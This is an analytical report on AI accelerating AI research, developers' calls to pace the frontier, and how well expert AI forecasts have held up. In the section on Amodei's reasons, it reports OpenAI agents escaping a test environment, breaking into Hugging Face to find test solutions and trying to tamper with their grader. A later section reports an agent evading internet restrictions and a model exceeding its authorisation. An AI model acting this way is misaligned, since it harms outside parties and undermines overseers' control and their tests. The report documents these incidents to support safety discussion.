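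By then the experiment was becoming unreliable. Some developers held back tasks that they expected AI to speed up, because they did not want to risk having to do them without it. Others, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to say how long any one task had taken. The missing tasks were probably those on which AI helped most, so the true speed-up could be much higher. METR thought developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but called its data "only very weak evidence" for how much more, as quoted in Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*. METR began redesigning the study.

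A survey avoids those problems but again relies on people's unreliable impressions. METR (2026) reported in May that the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. The median reported increase in the *value* of their work was smaller, between 1.4 and 2 times depending on the measure. Respondents put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025, when the first trial was finding a slowdown among a different group, and expected it to reach 2.5 times by March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any subgroup, perhaps because they knew about the trial.

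That month METR also criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey. In its review of the company's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The survey had too few respondents, its questions were coarse, and its framing could affect the answers. Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research well before it could do all of it.

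Others tried to estimate the productivity gain from the eightfold increase in code that Anthropic had reported. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, argued that the increase plausibly implied that researchers' overall productivity had more than doubled. If coding once took half of a researcher's time, and every project still needed the same mixture of code and other work, then even instant coding would let the researcher finish only twice as many projects, and so produce only twice as much code. An eightfold increase therefore means that researchers are producing more code relative to their other work, presumably because they find the extra code useful.

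A reader objected that teams can now test many more ideas in code but find good ones about as often as before. If that is right, most of the extra code contributes little to progress. Kwa acknowledged that other METR staff disagreed with his assumptions and conclusion.

### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025 OpenAI's Altman set a target of September 2026 for an AI assistant that could do an intern's research work, and March 2028 for a stronger AI researcher, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. The first target was more specific by March 2026, when *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) described it as an "autonomous AI research intern" that could handle tasks that take a person a few days.

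OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, announced that the company had reached the first target "according to our measurements". It defined the intern as AI that can do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Real interns have supervisors too, so "autonomous" and "under human direction" can describe the same system. But the later wording makes it easier to count work that required a lot of help as a success.

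Over the previous six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The definition refers to tasks that take a few days, and OpenAI gives no intervention rate for tasks that long. An AI classifier estimated the length of the tasks and judged whether the agents had succeeded.

Much of the other evidence shows heavy use of AI. By mid-August the median researcher, ranked by use of agents, was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. For every eight-hour day that its research staff worked, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days. This figure measures running time, so an agent that spends eight hours on a job a person could do in two still counts as a full day. OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments than before, but the company also had much more computing power.

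OpenAI acknowledged several of these problems. It wrote that the overall pace of progress probably would not keep up with its measures of activity, and that people still set research priorities and judged the results. One of its better pieces of evidence is that attendance fell at the office hours several teams held for researchers with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. This suggests that agents were solving problems that used to take up colleagues' time.

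OpenAI probably met its target under the published definition, but that definition is very easy to satisfy. It includes no success rate, no list of tasks and no limit on human help, so a handful of successful projects might be enough. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objected that the company had chosen the goal, defined it, measured it and graded itself.

A company that forecasts its own product also has some control over whether the forecast comes true. Altman could assign staff and chips to the research intern, whereas Simon, who predicted a computer chess champion in 1957, could not order the field to build one. Meeting the deadline therefore shows that OpenAI can plan its work, which requires some understanding of the technology, but it gives little reason to trust the company's forecasts about events it does not control. OpenAI also chooses the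 test, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether it met the deadline because it planned well or because the test was lenient.

OpenAI's second target, an automated researcher by March 2028, is still open. The company describes it as a system that works under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment. Before that date, OpenAI could say which projects the system must complete, how often it must succeed and how much help it may receive, and could let an outside group judge the results. Without such rules, it would be even harder to agree on whether a system counts as a "researcher" than on whether it counts as an "intern".

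### Anthropic's index and the twofold threshold

On 17 September 2026 Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index, which rates the company's own research and development on a scale devised by Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI does large pieces of work under close human direction. At AL4, AI "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises.

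Raj reported in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the measured areas had reached AL5. Anthropic made the ratings with its own models.

Anthropic's safety policy also sets a threshold for how much AI speeds up the company's progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises its two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The increase must also be plausibly due to AI rather than to more computing power or other inputs. Anthropic said in its August risk report that it did not believe its models had reached this point, according to *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (Rodriguez). The system card for Claude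 Opus 5.5, released in September, put the acceleration at 1.5 times or more.

These findings are consistent with the index, because a company does not become twice as fast when Claude leads a quarter of its work. Suppose staff spend a tenth as long as before on the 26 percent of work that Claude leads, three-quarters as long on the 64 percent where it collaborates, and just as long on the remaining 10 percent. Work that used to take 100 days would then take 2.6 + 48 + 10, or about 61 days, making the staff 1.65 times as fast. If half of the improvement in models comes from growth in computing power, and AI does not speed up that growth, the models would improve only about 1.3 times as fast.

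The index also does not measure how important each task is. Claude might lead much of the routine testing while people make the few decisions on which a new model depends. Any improvement in models would also be delayed, since research that Claude led in August could not improve a model that Anthropic had already trained.

### METR's investigation inside Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October, METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 members of staff. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true speedup was as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3.

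The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The system card for the model Haiku 5.5 had given 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explained that METR's figure was higher because it included unreleased models. Three of these had finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* observed that someone looking only at public models could still argue that the rate had not changed, apart from a single jump with Mythos.

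METR attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, though with great uncertainty. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, that share means AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration, but thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025. People still ran the research, using AI mainly as an assistant.

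In informal Slack polls, employees using the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, far above the overall estimate of about 2. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, since people had answered quickly and one person's gain does not carry over to the whole company. The gap is what one would expect from both the 2025 trial and Amdahl's law.

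But the employees were right that AI was making a large difference, and some well-informed outsiders had expected much less. According to Mowshowitz, METR's own team did not expect a substantial speed-up, and Greenblatt had predicted one of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's central estimate is well above that range, although its lower bound of 1.3 matches the top of it.

The report has important weaknesses. Its index covers tasks that are easy to check, and AI may improve faster on these than on the rest of research. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers have to trust METR's judgement more than METR would like. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but AI companies give it free access to their models.

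Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". This is a serious reason, but it also lets a company with a good safety argument for secrecy keep the public from checking its safety claims.

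### Did Anthropic cross its own line?

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, thought the report showed that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. In an early November version of its prospectus, the document a company gives investors before going public, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the company said it did not think this model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it told investors that it had met the threshold, basing this on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models".

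Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both November statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other about where the company expects its research to go. The policy lets Anthropic count what it expects as well as what it has observed, so the second statement is partly a forecast, and Anthropic will build the models that test it.

Anthropic had incentives in both directions. It plans to have made its models harder to steal, and to be monitoring its own AI development closely, by the time it reaches the threshold, which is a reason to delay finding that it has. But investors may pay more for a company whose research is accelerating. METR's similar estimate a few days earlier makes the declaration more credible, but METR worked from Anthropic's data, so the two are not independent.

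### Will the acceleration compound?

Cotra calculated that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. But the acceleration may not compound. The invented company in the table also nearly doubles its speed, just before it runs out of gains. A measured acceleration of 1.9 times is therefore consistent with both the early stage of a runaway process and the late stage of a limited one.

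Telling the two apart requires knowing what will hold research back next. METR saw no evidence that algorithms, computing power or data would be major bottlenecks over the next 12 months, but it was not confident, because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail. Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version. McCandlish said that in the coming weeks the company would publish its own analysis of its progress.

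## Developers' calls to slow down in 2026

Some of the people responsible for the acceleration at OpenAI and Anthropic have asked for a way to slow it. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a joint letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,171 signatures in an early version and later more than 1,300. In September, Amodei used the letter's title for an essay that called outright for a slower pace. Critics have questioned the danger and the motives of the people warning about it.

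### What the developers fear

The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance "beyond our ability to understand or control" the resulting systems. Society might need more time to improve security and oversight, they argued, but every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, which made it easier for people with different views to sign.

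The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the race to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* also quotes Danny Sawyer of Google, who thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. He signed anyway because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

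In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan identify three claims in the letter: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would be seriously risky, and that having the option to slow down is a good way to deal with the risk. They think the first two are uncertain but likely enough to justify cheap preparations now.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) went further, partly because he believed that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer. He attributed this mainly to AI helping to build its successors. METR's November report broadly supported his view for Anthropic, though it dated the faster progress from the previous autumn.

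His other reason was a security breach in July. OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, with their usual safeguards switched off. A group of AI agents escaped from the test environment, coordinated through a shared noticeboard and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to find solutions to the test. They also tried to tamper with the program grading them. The breach did little economic damage, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with similar aims could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought the damage might reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

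This forecast gives a window of March to September 2027, but it concerns what such a group *could* do. If no attack happens, Amodei can say that the capability existed and nobody used it. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) objects that he never explains how he arrived at the forecast. The objection is fair, because one breach in a test with the safeguards off is weak evidence of how soon AI could hijack the whole internet.

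Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023. Models then could not deceive people or act coherently in the world, so studying their risks would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can now learn a great deal from existing models. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wanted them to use the extra time from a slowdown to align models with human values, find out what happens inside them and test them more thoroughly.

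### From three steps to a proposed law

Amodei proposed first that each frontier company give outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access its employees have, so that they could check whether the company follows its own safety practices. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. They would need government support, because competition law restricts such agreements between rivals. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with China and other authoritarian states.

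The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels of agreement with China in the essay, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. Amodei's model for a speed limit was SALT, the Cold War talks that capped American and Soviet missiles. Satellites can count missiles, but a data centre that is training a new model looks the same from outside as one that is answering users' questions. Evaluators inside the companies could solve this problem in the United States, but China would have to admit evaluators too.

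The same article applies a mathematical model of a two-sided race, from a preprint by KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one situation, both sides would prefer to pause but each fears that the other will cheat. In another, the leader pauses and the laggard races to catch up. Amodei assumes the second, so he wants to keep advanced chips out of China. But in the model, the laggard stops racing when it becomes more afraid of catastrophe, not when it runs short of chips. If that is right, sharing evidence about dangerous incidents with Beijing would help more than export controls.

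In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, on 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed five principles for an American law. Companies would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it or using it internally. The government could block a model that failed independent tests, and every frontier company would have to accept embedded evaluators. A company would also have to wait before using a new model to build the next one, and meet safety thresholds before advancing further. Amodei still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

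The waiting period is the most concrete proposal. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei wants a wait of 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic already keeps new frontier models out of research on their successors for 14 days, except for safety work. Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

An example with invented figures shows why. If a company needs 120 days to build each model with help from the previous one, a 90-day wait lengthens the cycle to 210 days and a 14-day wait lengthens it to 134. If AI later cuts the building time to 10 days, the 90-day wait limits the company to one generation every 100 days, and the 14-day wait to one every 24. The rule therefore matters most when research is fastest. But it limits only how often new generations arrive, so a company could respond by making each one a larger improvement.

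### Support from rivals, resistance from governments

Altman replied in a post on the day of the September essay that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). He promised that OpenAI would admit independent evaluators too. Musk wrote "Dario is right" but later added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public (Outlook India, *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). Withholding them would do little about Amodei's main fear, since a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

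Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also expressed support. Google nevertheless released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Meta AI's chief scientist had signed the July letter, but Zuckerberg was less sympathetic. He implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down and said that Meta had delayed one of its own models, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

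President Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. He also said "whoever wins AI wins". In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes China's *Global Times*, which called the essay an attempt to preserve American dominance and exclude China.

Despite Trump's remarks, his administration adopted some milder measures. It agreed with China on a channel for reporting AI incidents, and according to Amodei, the White House accord of September recommended steps similar to embedded evaluators. But the accord is voluntary, and by December Congress had not passed the law Amodei wanted.

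Evaluators had started work at Anthropic by the end of November. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz wrote that the companies' promise of employee-like access had "not entirely survived contact with reality" because the companies were protecting their intellectual property. METR's November report was heavily redacted, which fits his account.

### The case that warnings are promotion

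In a 2021 essay, *You're Doing It Wrong*, the historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined the term "criti-hype" for criticism that repeats the seller's claims. A company announces that its product will transform society, and critics agree but describe the transformation as a nightmare. Neither side asks whether the product works that well. This makes the company look powerful and draws attention away from more ordinary problems, such as an unreliable product.

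Vinsel was writing about academics and journalists who criticise technology. There is more reason to be suspicious when the warning comes from the seller, because software that might take over the internet sounds extremely capable.

In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 because people might misuse it, for example to produce fake news. Amodei, then at OpenAI, co-authored the GPT-2 paper. Withholding the model brought it far more publicity than most research results receive. OpenAI released the full version that November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The company had presented the delay as a precaution, which can be reasonable even if nothing goes wrong, but the episode led many researchers to discount such warnings.

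The warnings of 2023 also required little of the developers who made them. In May of that year Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war but committed them to no action. That month Altman also said that OpenAI might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the planned AI law, though he soon backed down. In March Musk signed a letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and he incorporated his own AI company, xAI, the same month.

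Anthropic was preparing to go public when Amodei wrote his September essay, and The New Indian Express reported an expected valuation of more than $2 trillion. By 1 December the company had gone public at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, writes that Amodei was very concerned but "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO". Karpf also rejects Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators with bank supervisors, because bank supervisors can rely on serious government penalties. The November proposal partly addresses this objection, since it would let the government block a model.

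Il Foglio suspects that Anthropic is trying to raise its rivals' costs. The company accepts a burden voluntarily and then asks the state to impose it on everyone, including smaller competitors that can less easily afford it. The economist Bruce Yandle used the phrase "bootleggers and Baptists" for an alliance in which preachers demand a ban on selling alcohol and bootleggers profit from it. According to Il Foglio, Anthropic plays both roles.

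The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* also doubts that the evaluators are independent. It claims that METR gets some of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Amodei's sister. METR takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but critics can reasonably ask for evaluators with no such ties.

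A company that uses danger as advertising would be expected to keep issuing warnings and releasing models, whereas one that wants a cartel would be expected to accept limits if its rivals must accept them too. If a company slows down alone, that is strong evidence against the accusation of advertising but only weak evidence against the accusation of cartel-building, because a small sacrifice now may help it obtain a favourable law later.

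### What the companies gave up

OpenAI has paused or delayed more of its work than any other developer. Altman said the July breach forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In August OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until the 28th, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In September it announced a wider pause after an agent in training got around restrictions on internet access, the Press Trust of India reported.

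OpenAI then cancelled the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Withdrawing a flagship product a few weeks before its release is hard to explain as advertising.

But OpenAI also had commercial reasons for the cancellation. A model that exceeds its instructions might damage a customer's systems, and the company had just been through an embarrassing breach. A carmaker would delay a new car with faulty brakes for similar reasons. The cancellation is therefore good evidence that OpenAI believed its test results, but weaker evidence that its leaders fear losing control of AI altogether. The company's caution did not scare investors away. Reuters reported the next day, citing Bloomberg, that OpenAI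 was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, 64 percent more than in March.

Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and paused general releases of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the training delay, so the faulty-brakes explanation fits that delay less well. He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be half of a three-month lead. But outsiders cannot tell how much of the delay would have happened anyway for technical reasons.

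Some invented probabilities illustrate how much these sacrifices should change a sceptic's mind. Suppose the sceptic thinks a company is equally likely to be sincere or cynical. If 90 percent of sincere companies and 80 percent of cynical ones would publish a worried essay, reading one raises the chance that the company is sincere from 50 percent to only 53 percent. If 60 percent of sincere companies but only 20 percent of cynical ones would delay a model, a delay raises that chance to 75 percent, which still leaves a one-in-four chance that the company is cynical.

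Amodei's motives do not determine whether his warnings and forecasts are correct. METR, OpenAI and Hugging Face all published accounts of the July breach, so its basic facts do not rest on his word alone, but his forecast about the botnet has no comparable support.

### A slower future with the same builders

Barkett observed that the 2024 essays leave out slower development and development led by other institutions. Amodei now addresses the first, arguing at length for slower progress and explaining why he rejects a complete pause. He also writes that the size of the risks depends on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it, a very different view from calling its development inevitable.

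Barkett's point about institutions is stronger. Amodei no longer leaves the decisions to the industry, since he would let governments block models and evaluators monitor the companies. But none of his three steps or five principles would transfer the work to anyone else. He also makes his company's success part of the safety plan. Anthropic adopts good practices and rivals copy them to compete for staff and customers, which he calls a "race to the top" and which works better if Anthropic is ahead. Mowshowitz replies that staying ahead also pushes the others to build superintelligence faster. Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the field, and that his strategy would still partly work if Anthropic were behind.

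Some American politicians want to ban superintelligent AI permanently. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders wrote a bill to do so, which Casar promoted on the night Amodei published his second essay, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

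## Surveys and tournaments: AI researchers' forecasts against results

Amodei's warnings rest largely on his own view of how fast AI is advancing. Thousands of other AI researchers have also forecast dates in surveys that AI Impacts has run since 2016. The Forecasting Research Institute collects forecasts with nearer deadlines and has begun to score them. The "developers" in these studies are mostly researchers who publish papers, many of them at universities.

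### Four rounds of the AI Impacts survey

AI Impacts invites people who have recently published at leading AI conferences to take its surveys. It drew on two conferences in 2016 and 2022, and on five conferences and a journal after that. Its main question is about *high-level machine intelligence*, which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It asks respondents to ignore any advantage that comes from being human, as in jury service, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

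| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | 50 percent year for all tasks | 50 percent year for all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21 percent | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17 percent | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15 percent | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10 percent | 2042 | 2098 |

AI Impacts published the latest results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey, the organisers sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 replies and removed people they had invited by mistake. The answers were 21 months old on publication, so they don't reflect researchers' reactions to the models of 2025 and 2026.

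Between 2016 and 2024 the expected wait for high-level machine intelligence fell from 45 years to 18. Under the "twenty years away" pattern that Armstrong and Sotala looked for, the wait would have stayed about the same. Most of the drop came between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period in which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4.

The "50 percent year" is the year by which the average forecast reaches 50 percent. Each respondent gives several probabilities or dates, and AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each person's answers and then averages the curves. The result is not a date that half the researchers chose. If one researcher is 90 percent sure that the machines will exist by 2042 and another gives it 10 percent, the average is 50 percent, although neither thinks the odds are even. The average also includes some chance of much earlier dates. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the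 Future of AI* (2024), the report on the 2023 round, the combined forecast gave high-level machine intelligence a 10 percent chance by 2027.

### All tasks or all occupations

AI Impacts asked other respondents when every occupation would be fully automatable. In the latest round, they gave a 50 percent chance of this by 2098, which is 56 years after the equivalent date for all tasks. In 2023 the gap was 69 years.

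The two dates are hard to reconcile. A surgeon's job consists of tasks such as examining patients, operating and explaining the risks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do all of a surgeon's tasks and those of every other occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks.

The organisers do not know why the gap is so large, though they think the different definitions and question formats contribute. The word "task" may bring to mind something short and well defined, like transcribing a recording, while "occupation" may bring to mind a nurse or a plumber, whose work is varied and unpredictable. AI Impacts also asked about particular jobs before it asked about all of them, so respondents may have been thinking of the jobs that are hardest to automate.

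In the same survey, AI researchers gave a date of 2042 when asked about tasks and 2098 when asked about occupations, so they evidently have no settled opinion about the date. The wording of the question affects their answers more than eight years of progress. The direction of change is better evidence, because the wording stayed nearly the same between surveys. Since 2022, the date has moved 17 years earlier for tasks and 66 years earlier for occupations.

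Later writers can add to the confusion by defining high-level machine intelligence differently. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes it as the ability to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", which is a much lower standard than doing every task better and more cheaply.

Many researchers think AGI is close or already here when it is defined by a lower standard. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers, defining AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reported that 22.3 percent said AGI already existed, 24.3 percent expected it within two years and 19.4 percent in three to five years. The median answer therefore falls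 between 2029 and 2031. This small poll came almost two years after the AI Impacts survey, so recent progress may explain part of the difference.

### Who answers, and whether they change their minds

Nine in ten of the researchers whom AI Impacts invited in 2024 did not reply, which would bias the results if people with short timelines were more likely to reply. In 2023, most of the groups that AI Impacts could compare replied at similar rates. This makes bias from characteristics such as where people work less likely, but it doesn't rule out bias from their opinions. AI Impacts' *FAQ* notes that a larger survey of AI researchers had a response rate of only 4 percent.

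Each round also reaches different people, so a change in the average may reflect a change in the sample. A separate team avoided this problem in late 2019 by re-interviewing some of the researchers from 2016. According to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), their combined forecast moved later, from 2062 to 2076, but the group was too small for the change to be statistically significant.

None of the dates for high-level machine intelligence has arrived, but some narrower forecasts can be checked. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes a 2016 survey in which AI Impacts asked 32 questions about specific milestones. Respondents expected AI to write good high-school essays by about 2026. ChatGPT could do so by the end of 2022 or soon afterwards, at least three years early.

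### Scoring the mathematics olympiad forecast

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on threats to humanity, including AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The 169 participants were either experts in one of these subjects or *superforecasters*, generalists with an unusually good record of predicting world events. One question was when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

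AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The experts had given this an 8.6 percent chance and the superforecasters 2.3 percent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

The *Brier score* measures how wrong such forecasts are. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible one scores 1, and a forecast of 50 percent always scores 0.25. On the olympiad question the experts' figure gives (1 − 0.086)², or 0.84, and the superforecasters' gives (1 − 0.023)², or 0.95. The experts were less wrong, but both groups would have scored much better with a forecast of 50 percent.

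Because the difference is squared, a forecaster gets the best (lowest) expected score by giving the probability she believes. Suppose she believes that an event has a 30 percent chance. If she says 30 percent, her expected score is 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3², or 0.21. If she says 10 percent to sound more decisive, it rises to 0.3 × 0.9² + 0.7 × 0.1², or 0.25.

The tournament's three other resolved questions about AI tests covered MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (understanding of long texts). The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual result. The last row treats all four questions as yes-or-no questions.

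| Question | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4 percent | 9.3 percent |
| MMLU | 25 percent | 7.2 percent |
| QuALITY | 43.5 percent | 20.1 percent |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6 percent | 2.3 percent |
| Average Brier score | 0.58 | 0.82 |

Both groups underestimated AI on every question, and the superforecasters did so by more. But all four results depended on language models improving quickly after 2022, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four independent ones.

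### Why the two groups came out level

Taking all subjects together, the superforecasters were about as accurate on the 38 questions that had resolved as experts forecasting in their own field. Many of those questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, which favoured sceptical forecasters.

In an invented example, two people forecast 50 unrelated events, one giving each event a 2 percent chance and the other 9 percent. If one event happens, the first person has the better (lower) average Brier score, 0.020 against 0.025. If four happen, the second is slightly ahead, with 0.074 against 0.077. Someone who habitually says "probably not" can therefore have a good overall record and still fail badly in a field that is changing fast.

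The participants easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, but as individuals they failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. The median of all the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than their individual forecasts, but there was still no sign that it beat trend extrapolation. This modestly supports forecasters such as Aschenbrenner who extend trends, at least over a few years.

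The institute had also hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose long-term views to trust, but it found almost no correlation between the two. That leaves no good way to judge one of the most quoted results from AI Impacts. In its latest survey, the median researcher gave a 10 percent chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5 percent in 2023. The most accurate forecasters in the tournament were neither consistently more worried nor consistently less worried about such risks than the least accurate.

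### Forecasts that events quickly overtook

Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys experts, superforecasters and the public every month. In late 2025 it asked them to predict AI's best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert predicted 14 percent for 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent on one set of problems, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI*. Because the question counts the highest score, the result for 2026 cannot be lower than 33 percent.

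A reader of the institute's post pointed out that this set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had each solved one, for a total of three different problems, so the leap in general ability may have been smaller than it looks from the percentages. But luck alone is unlikely to explain the result, because a model with an independent 14 percent chance of solving each problem would solve five or more about one time in 20.

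The panel's forecast of METR's time horizons also became outdated quickly. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the best model could complete tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80 percent success. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours on 8 May, while the survey was still open.

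The experts' median date for a horizon of eight hours was 2030 and the superforecasters' was 2028, so this time the superforecasters expected faster progress. Going from 1.5 to 8 hours takes about 2.4 doublings. The experts' date allows at least a year and a half for each doubling, but Anthropic says the horizon now doubles about every four months, so the experts will be right only if progress slows dramatically.

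In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts gave a 60 percent chance that by 2040 AI would have helped solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics. The Riemann Hypothesis is one of the seven, and if the proof reported in November 2026 holds up, it came about 13 years before 2040.

### AGI by 2050, with conditions

The panel's median date for AGI, in the survey of April and May 2026, was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. These dates come with several conditions:

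- The AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks.
- It must be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.
- More than half of the panel must agree that such a system exists.
- The date assumes that this happens before 2100, which both groups thought 80 percent likely.

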